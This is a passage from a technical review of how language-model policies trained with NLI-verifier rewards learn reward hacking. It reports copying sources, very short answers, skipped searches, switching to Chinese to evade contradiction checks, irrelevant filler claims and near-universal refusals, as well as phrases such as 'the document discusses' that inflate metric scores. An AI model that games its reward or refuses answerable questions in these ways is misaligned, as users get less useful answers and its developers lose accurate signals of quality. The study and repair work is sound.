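| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The policy trained with the copy penalty has the lowest error rate, but only because it rarely answers. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. Exact match on ASQA stayed within about one point of the untrained models' scores.

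Human readers also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the judge model's labels showed. They labelled one random authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which model had written it. For Llama-3.1-8B, they judged 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC, a reduction of a quarter. By the judge model's labels, the reduction on the same model and dataset was more than a third. Readers also compared 75 pairs of answers, preferring ASC's in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied.

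Removing ASC's copy test raised the share of copied words to 33%, more than before training. Removing the vacuity test doubled the error rate on one of the new datasets, from 3.7% to 7.5%. When Pham and colleagues kept both tests but went back to one advantage per answer, copying rose only to 25%, while errors increased on four of the five datasets. The sentence reward, which lacks both tests, increased copying even though it compares sentences individually. The copy test is therefore the main protection against copying, and the sentence-level comparison mainly makes the authored sentences more reliable.

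The copy test only compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A policy could learn to change just enough words to pass. This did not happen here, since ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do it. The largest policy had nine billion parameters, and each competing method was trained only once per model.

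ASC can also make a policy too willing to answer. When the passages didn't contain the answer and the untrained model correctly refused to give one, the judge usually preferred that refusal to the ASC-trained policy's attempt.

### Verifier error or incomplete goal?

A policy can learn to copy even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The RAGTruth dataset includes human labels for 131,087 sentences written by language models, and annotators found errors in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the authored ones. A perfect verifier would reproduce that difference, so the reward would still rise by about 0.10 as an answer went from fully authored to fully copied. The rise for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA was 0.111. The two figures come from different texts, but a better verifier would not remove the incentive to copy, which would disappear only if the policy's own sentences became as reliable as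 copied ones.

The verifier may still encourage copying. Pham and colleagues sorted grounded and unsupported authored sentences by how closely their wording resembled the nearest passage sentence. The verifier accepted 91% of the closest third and 75% of the most distant third. The distant sentences may contain more errors, or the verifier may underrate accurate paraphrases, as the models that failed HANS might. Human labels for the same sentences would distinguish between these explanations.

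Copying also appears when the reward comes from human preferences instead of an entailment model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarization policy on 60,000 human comparisons. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly.

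Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions told the labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have checked for copied text because that was faster than checking the facts, which would give them the same preference for shared words as an NLI model. This second explanation would help account for the surprising result that labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

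For the question-answering runs, the human error rates suggest that most of the incentive to copy came from the reward leaving out the prompt's requirement that the policy use its own words. The accepted refusals are different because the verifier gave credit to statements it could not check.

### Where quotation is wanted

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) want models to copy more. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, they argue that in fields such as medicine a quotation is safer than a paraphrase, and that readers can check it against the source without a separate citation. They noticed that among six models answering RAGTruth questions, those that copied more also made fewer unsupported statements. They then used prompts to produce answers with a lot of copied text and trained models with DPO to prefer those answers.

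Their main test, FaithEval, uses passages that contradict common knowledge, so a model has to answer from the passage rather than from memory. Trained on only 365 examples, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. Copying may not explain the whole gain. Of the training examples, 241 came from FaithEval itself, though the researchers removed these from the test. The preferred answers in the training data also ended with the correct conclusion, while many of the rejected ones ended with a wrong one. On ConFiQA, a similar dataset that they did not use for training, the lead was smaller, at 5 to 9 points over the best competing method that had not trained on it either.

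Long and colleagues warn that their models may copy a source's errors or bias word for word. Copied text can also be irrelevant to the question. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate answers from four commercial search engines. Engines with more accurate citations tended to give less useful answers, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suspect that these engines copied more from web pages, including statements with little relevance to the query, but four engines are too few to establish this.

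Pham and colleagues accept that some applications call for quotation and say that an ordinary support reward already produces it. Their own GRPO run suggests that this overstates what the reward achieves. The run produced plenty of copied text, but exact match fell by 18 points, and readers who want quotations still need them to answer the question. Long and colleagues avoid relying on support alone by also selecting training answers for fluency and relevance to the question.

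## Short, empty and evidence-free answers

Besides copying, a policy can get a verifier to accept its sentences by changing what it says, for instance by leaving out doubtful details or adding true statements that nobody asked for. Similarly, when Pham and colleagues penalized copying, their policy began producing refusals and empty sentences.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score a summary against its source. SummaC-Conv applies an NLI model to pairs of sentences, and QuestEval generates and answers questions. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to score text. ChatGPT-DA prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score.

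The researchers trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the proportion of new words. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if the network was confidently wrong. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped most sharply on the others. The split resembles Gururangan and colleagues' division of NLI pairs into easy and hard, and has a similar weakness. Hard summaries may contain subtler errors or more doubtful labels, so the drop doesn't prove that a metric uses the surface features.

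In a second, more direct test, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries whose factual errors people had corrected with minimal edits. They also had GPT-4 edit the faulty versions in ways that should not affect the facts, such as replacing words with synonyms. A good metric's score should change with the corrections but not with the other edits. ChatGPT-DA came closest to this, while QuestEval's scores hardly changed with the corrections. With most of the other metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised a faulty summary's score as much as correcting the error did.

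A support rate has a milder form of this problem. If one sentence in a three-sentence answer is false, correcting it raises the rate from 67% to 100%, while adding one supported sentence raises it to 75%. A policy that cannot identify the false sentence can still raise its score by adding true ones.

UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores after a harmless edit that replaced a statement such as "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" with one saying that the author "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought". The lower scores are consistent with the negation cue in NLI data, although the second version is also harder to follow.

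Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found the same weakness with science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. They tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the verifier that Pham and colleagues used as a reward. Its scores hardly changed under most harmless edits, but it had trouble with equivalent negations, especially in the legal texts, and UniEval had trouble with them in all three kinds of text. GPT-4o wrote the edits and an NLI model checked that they kept the meaning, though that check may be least reliable for negation.

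Other biases could encourage a policy to stay close to one passage. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of the source.

### Phrases that raise any score

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to inflate the scores. They looked for word pairs typical of the summaries that each metric had rated in its top fifth. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they used "the document discusses" as one test phrase. They also wrote a full sentence, "The summary entails the information the document discusses", and adapted its wording to each metric.

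These phrases on their own scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The table gives one example for each metric, which the researchers chose for its large effect.

| Metric | Subject of the summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
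|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Number of people in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Benefits of byte pair encoding | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | UK release of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

In the UniEval and MiniCheck examples, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the other two scores. The metric may therefore still rate the original sentence just as low, with the phrase only raising the average. In the other two examples, the combined score is well above the average, so the phrase has a further effect.

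ChatGPT-DA hardly responded to the phrases, but it showed a low rate of attestation bias, relying on prior knowledge instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to state something false, each with two summaries, one matching the altered article and one matching reality. In 3% of cases, it gave the higher score to the summary that the article did not support, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate.

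Nobody trained a policy in these experiments, so they show that a reward gap exists but not that a policy would discover it during training. Under the idealized amplification formula, a constant bonus of 0.15 at β = 0.04 would raise a phrase from 1% of answers to 30%. A summarizer could easily write "the document discusses" by chance, since the words came from real summaries, but it might never write the full sentence that the researchers composed.

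### Four verifiers for one medical agent

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions with a search tool, and compared four NLI verifiers as part of the reward. The table shows how each verifier works and how the policy trained with it did on 1,479 test questions. BERTScore measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a physician-written reference. The untrained model scored 0.538.

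| Verifier | Who splits the answer into claims | Who judges the claims | Support rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-NLI | A program, by sentence | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
| MedNLI classifier | A program, by sentence | PubMedBERT, trained on clinical NLI pairs | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron-3-8B | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-NLI | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |

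The reward is

R = r · (1 + φ) + P

where r measures the quality of the answer, φ comes from the verifier, and P is a penalty for bad formatting. For each claim, the verifier contributes its confidence multiplied by 1 if the evidence entails the claim, by 0 if the verdict is neutral, and by −1.5 if the evidence contradicts it. φ is the average over all claims. P is −0.5 if the answer lacks the required tag and −0.3 if it has fewer than 50 characters.

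The quality term is

r = 0.58 · EM + 0.25 · F1 + 0.17 · L

EM is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. F1 measures their word overlap. L is a length score that reaches its maximum of 1 at 80 characters.

Ji and colleagues multiply r by the verifier's term so that a wrong answer cannot earn much by being well supported, but the length score undermines this. The reference answers have more than 500 characters, so an exact match is very unlikely, and F1 is usually around 0.2. For a typical answer, r is then about 0.22, with 0.05 from F1 and 0.17 from the length score. The verifier's term therefore mostly multiplies the length score, which a wrong answer can earn in full with only 80 characters.

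Suppose the verifier is 95% confident in every verdict that is not neutral, and three answers have the same F1 of 0.2.

| Answer | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, entailed | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Four claims, three entailed and one neutral | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Four claims, three entailed and one contradicted | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The second answer would need an F1 of 0.32 to earn as much as the short answer, and the third would need 0.58. Adding details can raise F1, but each added claim might lower φ.

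### A verifier that called everything neutral

The Likelihood-NLI verifier labelled between 97% and 99% of claims neutral, so φ was close to 0 for every answer and the verifier had almost no influence on training. Its test accuracy did not predict this problem. A distilled version of Meditron had scored 81.2% on NLI in earlier work, close to the 84.1% that the MedNLI classifier scored on its own test.

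Ji and colleagues traced the problem to several causes. The system cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which left only a sentence or two of evidence. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the support rate from 0% to 35.7%. The rate rose further to 37.5% when GPT-4o-mini split the answers into single claims, and to between 65.6% and 77.5% when GPT-4o-mini also judged the claims. "Neutral" may often have been the right verdict for the shortened passages. Ji and colleagues say that the MedNLI classifier accepted about half of the claims on the same evidence, so some of those acceptances may have been errors.

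The policy trained with Likelihood-NLI still matched the best BERTScore, and GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of its claims supported. Ji and colleagues attribute its improvement over the untrained model to the rest of the training setup, which taught it to give complete answers in the right format.

### Shorter answers, no searches, then Chinese

GPT-NLI gave the strongest signal, and the policy repeatedly learned new ways to score well with it. Each time, Ji and colleagues added a countermeasure and trained again.

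| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-NLI as the verifier | Answers shrink from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for bad formatting and very short answers | Length recovers to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involve no search |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of answers involve a search, but length falls to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, depending on the question | 64.4% of answers are in Chinese |
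| Instruction to answer in English | The Chinese answers disappear |

The first change is expected, given the reward formula. An answer of 130 characters already earns the full length score, and because it makes fewer claims, a contradiction is less likely. The effect of the penalty is harder to explain, since it applies only below 50 characters and the average answer was well above that. Some answers may have been much shorter than the average.

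Ji and colleagues suggest that the policy switched to Chinese because a verifier with an English prompt was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese answers. They also say that the Chinese answers earned a similar F1. This is surprising because a Chinese answer shares few words with an English reference, but losing F1 entirely would lower r by only about 0.05 before the verifier's term is applied. Scoring the same answers in both languages would test their explanation.

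The changes also appeared in order within a single run without countermeasures. The reward levelled off around step 50, answers became shorter around step 60, searches dropped around step 110, and other languages appeared around step 140. GRPO may have contributed to this, since it keeps making full-sized updates even when all the answers score nearly the same.

The KL penalty was also very weak, at 0.001, whereas Pham and colleagues used 0.04. Ji and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would not have helped, but they varied only the weight of the verifier's term.

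### One run per verifier

Ji and colleagues conclude that a verifier with a moderate support rate trains a better policy than one with a high support rate. Their main evidence is that the policy trained with the MedNLI classifier had a BERTScore of 0.600, against 0.591 for the policy trained with GPT-NLI. They trained each policy only once and say that a difference this small could be noise.

When they halved the weight of the verifier's term, the MedNLI policy scored 0.531 and the GPT-NLI policy 0.547. When they doubled it, the scores were 0.545 and 0.584. The classifier therefore came out ahead only at the original weight, which gives more reason for doubt.

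Another pair of runs suggests how large the noise could be. One kept the verifier running but set its weight in the reward to zero, and the policy scored 0.576. The other used Likelihood-NLI, whose neutral verdicts also added nothing to the reward, and the policy scored 0.605. The runs were not identical, because the policies saw different feedback while writing. Still, the rewards were nearly the same, and the difference in scores was three times as large as the one between the classifier and GPT-NLI.

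The support rates are not directly comparable either. The GPT-NLI prompt penalizes neutral verdicts, which pushes the verifier to call a claim supported or contradicted even when the evidence is inconclusive. Some of the 86.1% may come from this instruction. The paper also gives the support rate of the MedNLI policy as 54.0% in one place and 80.1% in another.

A high support rate did not always lead to short answers or skipped searches. When Ji and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with the MedNLI classifier, it had a support rate of 85.3% but did not go through this sequence. The sequence is better established than the comparison of verifiers, because a drop from 394 to 130 characters is far too large to be measurement noise. But one series of runs on one model is not enough to tell how often it would happen.

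### True statements that nobody asked for

A policy can also make its answers longer without making them more useful. Chen and colleagues, who built the factuality system at Meta, saw this in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

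A reward for precision, the share of claims that are supported, had been expected to make answers shorter, because it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty. A shorter answer raises expected precision only if the policy can choose claims that are more likely to be right. If every claim had the same chance of being right, expected precision would be the same for one claim as for fifty. If a policy could make four claims with chances of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its expected precision would be 0.82 with all four and 0.99 with only the first.

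Their reward has three terms:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, is also the judge.

The "+ 1" in the first term avoids division by zero, but it also rewards longer answers. One supported claim out of one earns 0.5, and ten out of ten earn 0.91. Adding a supported claim raises the term by

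(T + 1 − S) / [ (T + 1)(T + 2) ]

which is always positive, because S cannot exceed T. The claim's relevance makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of a policy's answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
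|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the reward was precision alone, the answers contained more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o rated them lower. Adding the detail term strengthened both effects. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in these answers that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points.

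Irrelevant claims can still earn credit under the relevance term, but they risk losing the judge's preference. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, and the policy adds ten true but irrelevant ones. Without the detail term, the reward for precision rises by 0.053. Losing the judge's preference lowers the reward by 0.1, so adding the claims raises the expected reward unless it reduces the chance of winning by more than 53 percentage points. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, the total gain is 0.081 and the threshold rises to 81 points. This may be why the win rate fell below 50% again when Chen and colleagues gave more weight to detail.

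Chen and colleagues did not have people evaluate the answers, because checking a long answer by hand is expensive. GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole, so a win rate reflects more than relevance.

### The attempt to reproduce it

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces this method under the name FactGRPO. The study calls supported but irrelevant claims "filler". In the biographies its FactGRPO policy wrote, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

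In one extreme example, the policy was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, which is what 13 supported claims out of 13 would earn. In another, the policy was asked about a humorist called Shaolin, wrote about the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. Both answers come from the first run, which left out the relevance term by mistake. In a second run that included the term, the reward still rose with the amount of filler. The term can add at most 0.1 to the reward, and it added 0.03 on average.

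The study calls this reward hacking, but its figures do not show that training made filler more common. During training, the average number of filler claims fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per biography and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 per answer to more general questions. The reward gave the policy an incentive to write more filler, but the policy had hardly changed. It trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run, and its reward stayed almost flat. The relevance term made no measurable difference in this short run, but that does not refute the improvement that Chen and colleagues reported after full training.

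The filler counts are probably too high as well. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the labels a language model had given them. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

Some credited claims were not useful statements. For a singer's biography, the claim extractor turned song titles into separate claims, and the verifier accepted them. In another biography, the extractor counted "was a community leader" twice. A policy could raise its reward by repeating claims, though the study does not show one learning to do so.

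### Refusals and one-word answers

The same study reproduced KnowRL, a method whose reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for trying is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The reward formula favors refusing over answering whenever p is below 2/3, but whether the policy came to refuse almost every time depended on how it was trained. In four runs, it ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. In a fifth, which combined preliminary supervised training with a lower learning rate, it refused only 0.2% of the time.

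Refusing more questions can raise a model's reported accuracy even when it gives fewer correct answers. This happened with a model released by KnowRL's developers on a set of 500 difficult factual questions. Its refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure counts only the questions it answered. Refusing may be sensible for a model that is nearly always wrong, but the higher accuracy does not mean that it knows more.

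Very short answers can also come from supervised training rather than the reward. Another method in the study, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FAITH's supervised stage, in which the model imitates short answers to quiz questions, had already cut the length to three words before reinforcement learning began.

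### Which behaviours trace back to NLI shortcuts

Verifier errors and incomplete goals both appear among these behaviours, and only some of them resemble the known shortcuts of NLI models.

| Behaviour | Did a trained policy do it? | Source of the problem | Known NLI shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmless negations | Not tested | Verifier error | Negation cue |
| Adding content-free phrases | Not tested | Verifier error, plus averaging over sentences | Similar to a claim-only cue |
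| Keeping answers very short | Yes | Incomplete goal | None |
| Skipping the search | Yes | Unclear | Possibly attestation bias |
| Answering in Chinese | Yes | Probably verifier error | None |
| Adding true but irrelevant statements | Yes | Incomplete goal | None |
| Refusing to answer | Yes | Incomplete goal | None |

SNLI's entailed hypotheses also tend to be short, but that cue does not explain the medical agent's short answers. GPT-NLI splits an answer into claims before judging them, so the answer's total length has little to do with the length of each claim. Even with a perfect verifier, a policy could raise its reward by dropping its least certain claims.

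The content-free phrases raise the score regardless of the source, as claim-only cues do, but they are not among the cues that researchers found in SNLI. The fragment "the document discusses" is not a claim, and a verifier that scored it 0.98 made an error. The summary's higher score, however, comes partly from the averaging.

The skipped searches are the most likely case of a trained policy exploiting a known shortcut. GPT-4o-mini may have relied on knowledge from its training to accept claims without retrieved evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace found this tendency in the same model, though only at a low rate and with a different prompt. But the system was designed to run its automatic check after a search, so an answer given without a search may not have been checked. φ would then have been 0, and the policy would have given up the chance of a bonus but avoided the risk of a contradiction.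 In that case, the fault lay in the reward, which did not require evidence, rather than in the verifier.

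## Removing shortcuts from the verifier

A developer who knows that a verifier relies on a cue can change its training method or training data, or correct its scores afterwards. Most published repairs date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers tested them on BERT and similar models, which are small by current standards. The tests measured how well the repaired models classify fixed pairs of texts, not how well they work as rewards.

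### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the main model together with a partner that is biased on purpose:

1. The biased model sees only the cue. For claim-only cues, it gets the claim without the evidence. For word overlap, it gets features such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
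2. The main model sees both texts.
3. For each label, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.
4. The main model learns from the errors of this combined prediction.
5. After training, the developer discards the biased model.

In logarithms, with p_b for the biased model, p_m for the main model and Z for the rescaling constant, the combined prediction is

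log p_c(y) = log p_b(y) + log p_m(y) − log Z

Suppose a claim contains "not", and the claim-only model has learned that such claims are usually refuted.

| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Main model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. If "refuted" is correct, this factor is 0.16, compared with 0.60 in ordinary training. If "supported" is correct, it is 0.92 instead of 0.70. The main model therefore learns almost six times as much from the counterexample as from the pair whose label the cue already predicts.

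If training succeeds perfectly, the combined prediction matches the true probabilities, so the main model's own output is proportional to

p(label | claim, evidence) / p(label | claim)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the evidence given the claim and the label. The main model then measures how well the evidence fits each label, and the claim's wording no longer favours any of them. But this works only if the biased model has learned nothing except the cue, because any real understanding it has is divided out too.

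### Reweighting and softer labels

A simpler repair gives less weight to examples that the biased model gets right. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplies the ordinary loss by

(1 − p_b(correct label))^γ

With γ = 2, the example above has a weight of 0.04 if the claim is refuted and 0.81 if it is supported. Setting γ to 1 gives plain example reweighting.

Downweighting so many examples can lower overall accuracy. With InferSent, an older sentence encoder, the focal loss raised accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard pairs and lost only one point overall.

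Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found a similar drop in MultiNLI accuracy with product of experts. They traced most of the drop to examples that the biased model gets right, from which the main model learns little. Adding the biased model back after training restored the accuracy but brought back the errors on HANS.

Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps all the examples at full weight but makes their labels less certain. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record its probabilities p for every training example. They then soften these probabilities according to b, the biased model's probability for the correct label:

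new pⱼ = pⱼ^(1 − b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − b)

Finally, they train a new model to reproduce the softened probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and b is 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If b is 0.1, they are 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. The correct label keeps the highest probability, but the new model learns to assign it less probability when the cue alone would have been enough to predict it.

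Some of the benefit is unrelated to the cue, since the new model's HANS score still rose from 61.1% to 64.4% when Utama and colleagues trained it on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities. The full method reached 69.1%. The lower confidence could also be a drawback in a verifier used as a reward, because a true claim that repeats the evidence's words might score below a high threshold.

### When nobody has named the cue

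All of these methods require a biased model, so someone has to specify the bias. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a model too small to learn much beyond the bias. This weak learner, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. It takes both texts as input and trains on the same data as the main model.

In 43% of 1,000 MultiNLI training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment when the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Negation and word overlap are the two best-known cues in the dataset, so TinyBERT had found both by itself.

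With TinyBERT as the biased model in a product of experts, BERT's accuracy on HANS's false claims rose from 27% to 56%. Its accuracy on the true claims fell from 98% to 81%, so some of the gain came from rejecting more claims in general. Adding the ordinary loss back made both changes smaller, with accuracy at 41% on the false claims and 95% on the true ones.

A stronger weak learner, with 41 million parameters, made the main model much worse. The main model rejected 97% of the false claims but accepted only 3% of the true ones, and its MultiNLI accuracy was 28%, below chance. The weak learner had probably learned part of the real task, which the main model was then trained to do without. The main model ended up with something close to the opposite shortcut, treating overlap as a reason to reject a claim.

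### Changing the data

Developers can also remove training examples that contain the cue. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched hypotheses for phrases that tend to appear with one label, such as "video games", which appears with contradiction 85% of the time in their data. They deleted every SNLI training pair containing a phrase that predicts its label more than 80% of the time, which left 67% of the data. The accuracy of ESIM, one of the models they retrained, rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 86.2% overall. A stricter threshold of 50% left only 4% of the data and lowered accuracy on both hard and easy pairs.

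Adding examples wastes less data. Counterfactual pairs keep the claim and change the evidence so that the label changes, as in FEVER Symmetric and VitaminC. Thorne and Vlachos inoculated models already trained on FEVER by training them a little further on about 700 symmetric pairs, which break the shortcut. BERT's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 87.1% on other symmetric pairs but fell from 86.9% to 78.8% on FEVER. The new pairs include no "not enough info" examples, so the model partly forgot that label. This would be a serious fault in a verifier used as a reward, since many unsupported claims should get that label.

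To limit the forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter before the extra training and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how much the model's predictions on the original data depend on that parameter, so the penalty is larger for changes to important parameters. With this penalty, BERT scored 82.2% on FEVER and 85.1% on the symmetric pairs.

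The simplest method, mixing the new pairs into FEVER and training from the start, did not reduce performance on FEVER. It helped BERT little, leaving it at 79.2% on the symmetric pairs, but raised RoBERTa, the stronger model, from 78.3% to 87.0%. Elastic weight consolidation brought RoBERTa only slightly higher, to 89.6%, and lowered its FEVER score by three points.

Adversarial training here changes the model's internal representation instead of the data. A second classifier tries to guess the label from the representation of the hypothesis, and the main model learns to make that guess difficult. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite two such experiments by Belinkov and colleagues, in which InferSent scored 66.3% and 55.6% on SNLI's hard pairs, compared with 68.9% for their own version trained without debiasing. They suggest that the method also removes information the model needs to compare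 the two sentences.

### Gains and costs

The table shows percentage accuracy for BERT-base before and after each repair. It includes InterpoLL, a newer method introduced in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025). The MultiNLI and FEVER results show how each repair affects accuracy on ordinary data. Guessing would give 50% on HANS and FEVER Symmetric.

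| Repair | Study | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 84.5 or 86.5 | 56.5 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 | 86.0 → 83.1 | 56.5 → 64.0 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | 85.8 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 60.5 |
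| Weak learner | Sanh and colleagues | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 | 85.6 → 82.0 | 55.1 → 60.0 |
| Inoculation with elastic weight consolidation | Thorne and Vlachos | – | – | 86.9 → 82.2 | 74.8 → 85.1 |
| InterpoLL | Korakakis and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 88.4 → 87.8 | 55.9 → 68.7 |

The FEVER figure for product of experts is uncertain. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.5%, which would be a small gain, but Sanh and colleagues quote that result as 84.5%. Two other studies support a loss of about two points. Utama and colleagues measured a drop from 85.8% to 83.3%, and Korakakis and colleagues measured a drop from 88.4% to 86.5%.

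The gain on FEVER Symmetric also varies. It was ten points in the first of these studies, and four and six in the other two. Even a ten-point gain closes less than a quarter of the gap between BERT's original score and 100%. Inoculation looks far better, but the inoculated models were trained on exactly the kind of pairs used in the test and started from a much higher score.

HANS has no validation set, so some researchers have tuned their methods on the test set itself. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this with the focal loss, to match a competing study, its score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%.

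### Repairs since 2025

InterpoLL also uses a weak model to sort the training examples. When the weak model gets an example right, InterpoLL mixes the main model's internal representation of that example with its representation of another that has the same label but that the weak model got wrong. The second example makes up at most half of the mixture. The largest model that Korakakis and colleagues tested, T5 with three billion parameters, still used shortcuts, since InterpoLL raised its score from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 72.4% to 79.7% on FEVER Symmetric.

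In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava applied product of experts to the cues their system found automatically. BERT's HANS score rose from 52% to 64%, and RoBERTa's from 74% to 78%. Another method, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups of examples, worked best for detecting toxic comments but did not help with NLI.

For generative models, a developer can state the misleading cue in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* describes a method for training a model to give the correct answer when the prompt contains good advice about the task, and to assign that answer a lower probability when the prompt contains bad advice. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed patients from written cases, some of which included someone else's early suggestion. In training, these suggestions were right 70% of the time.

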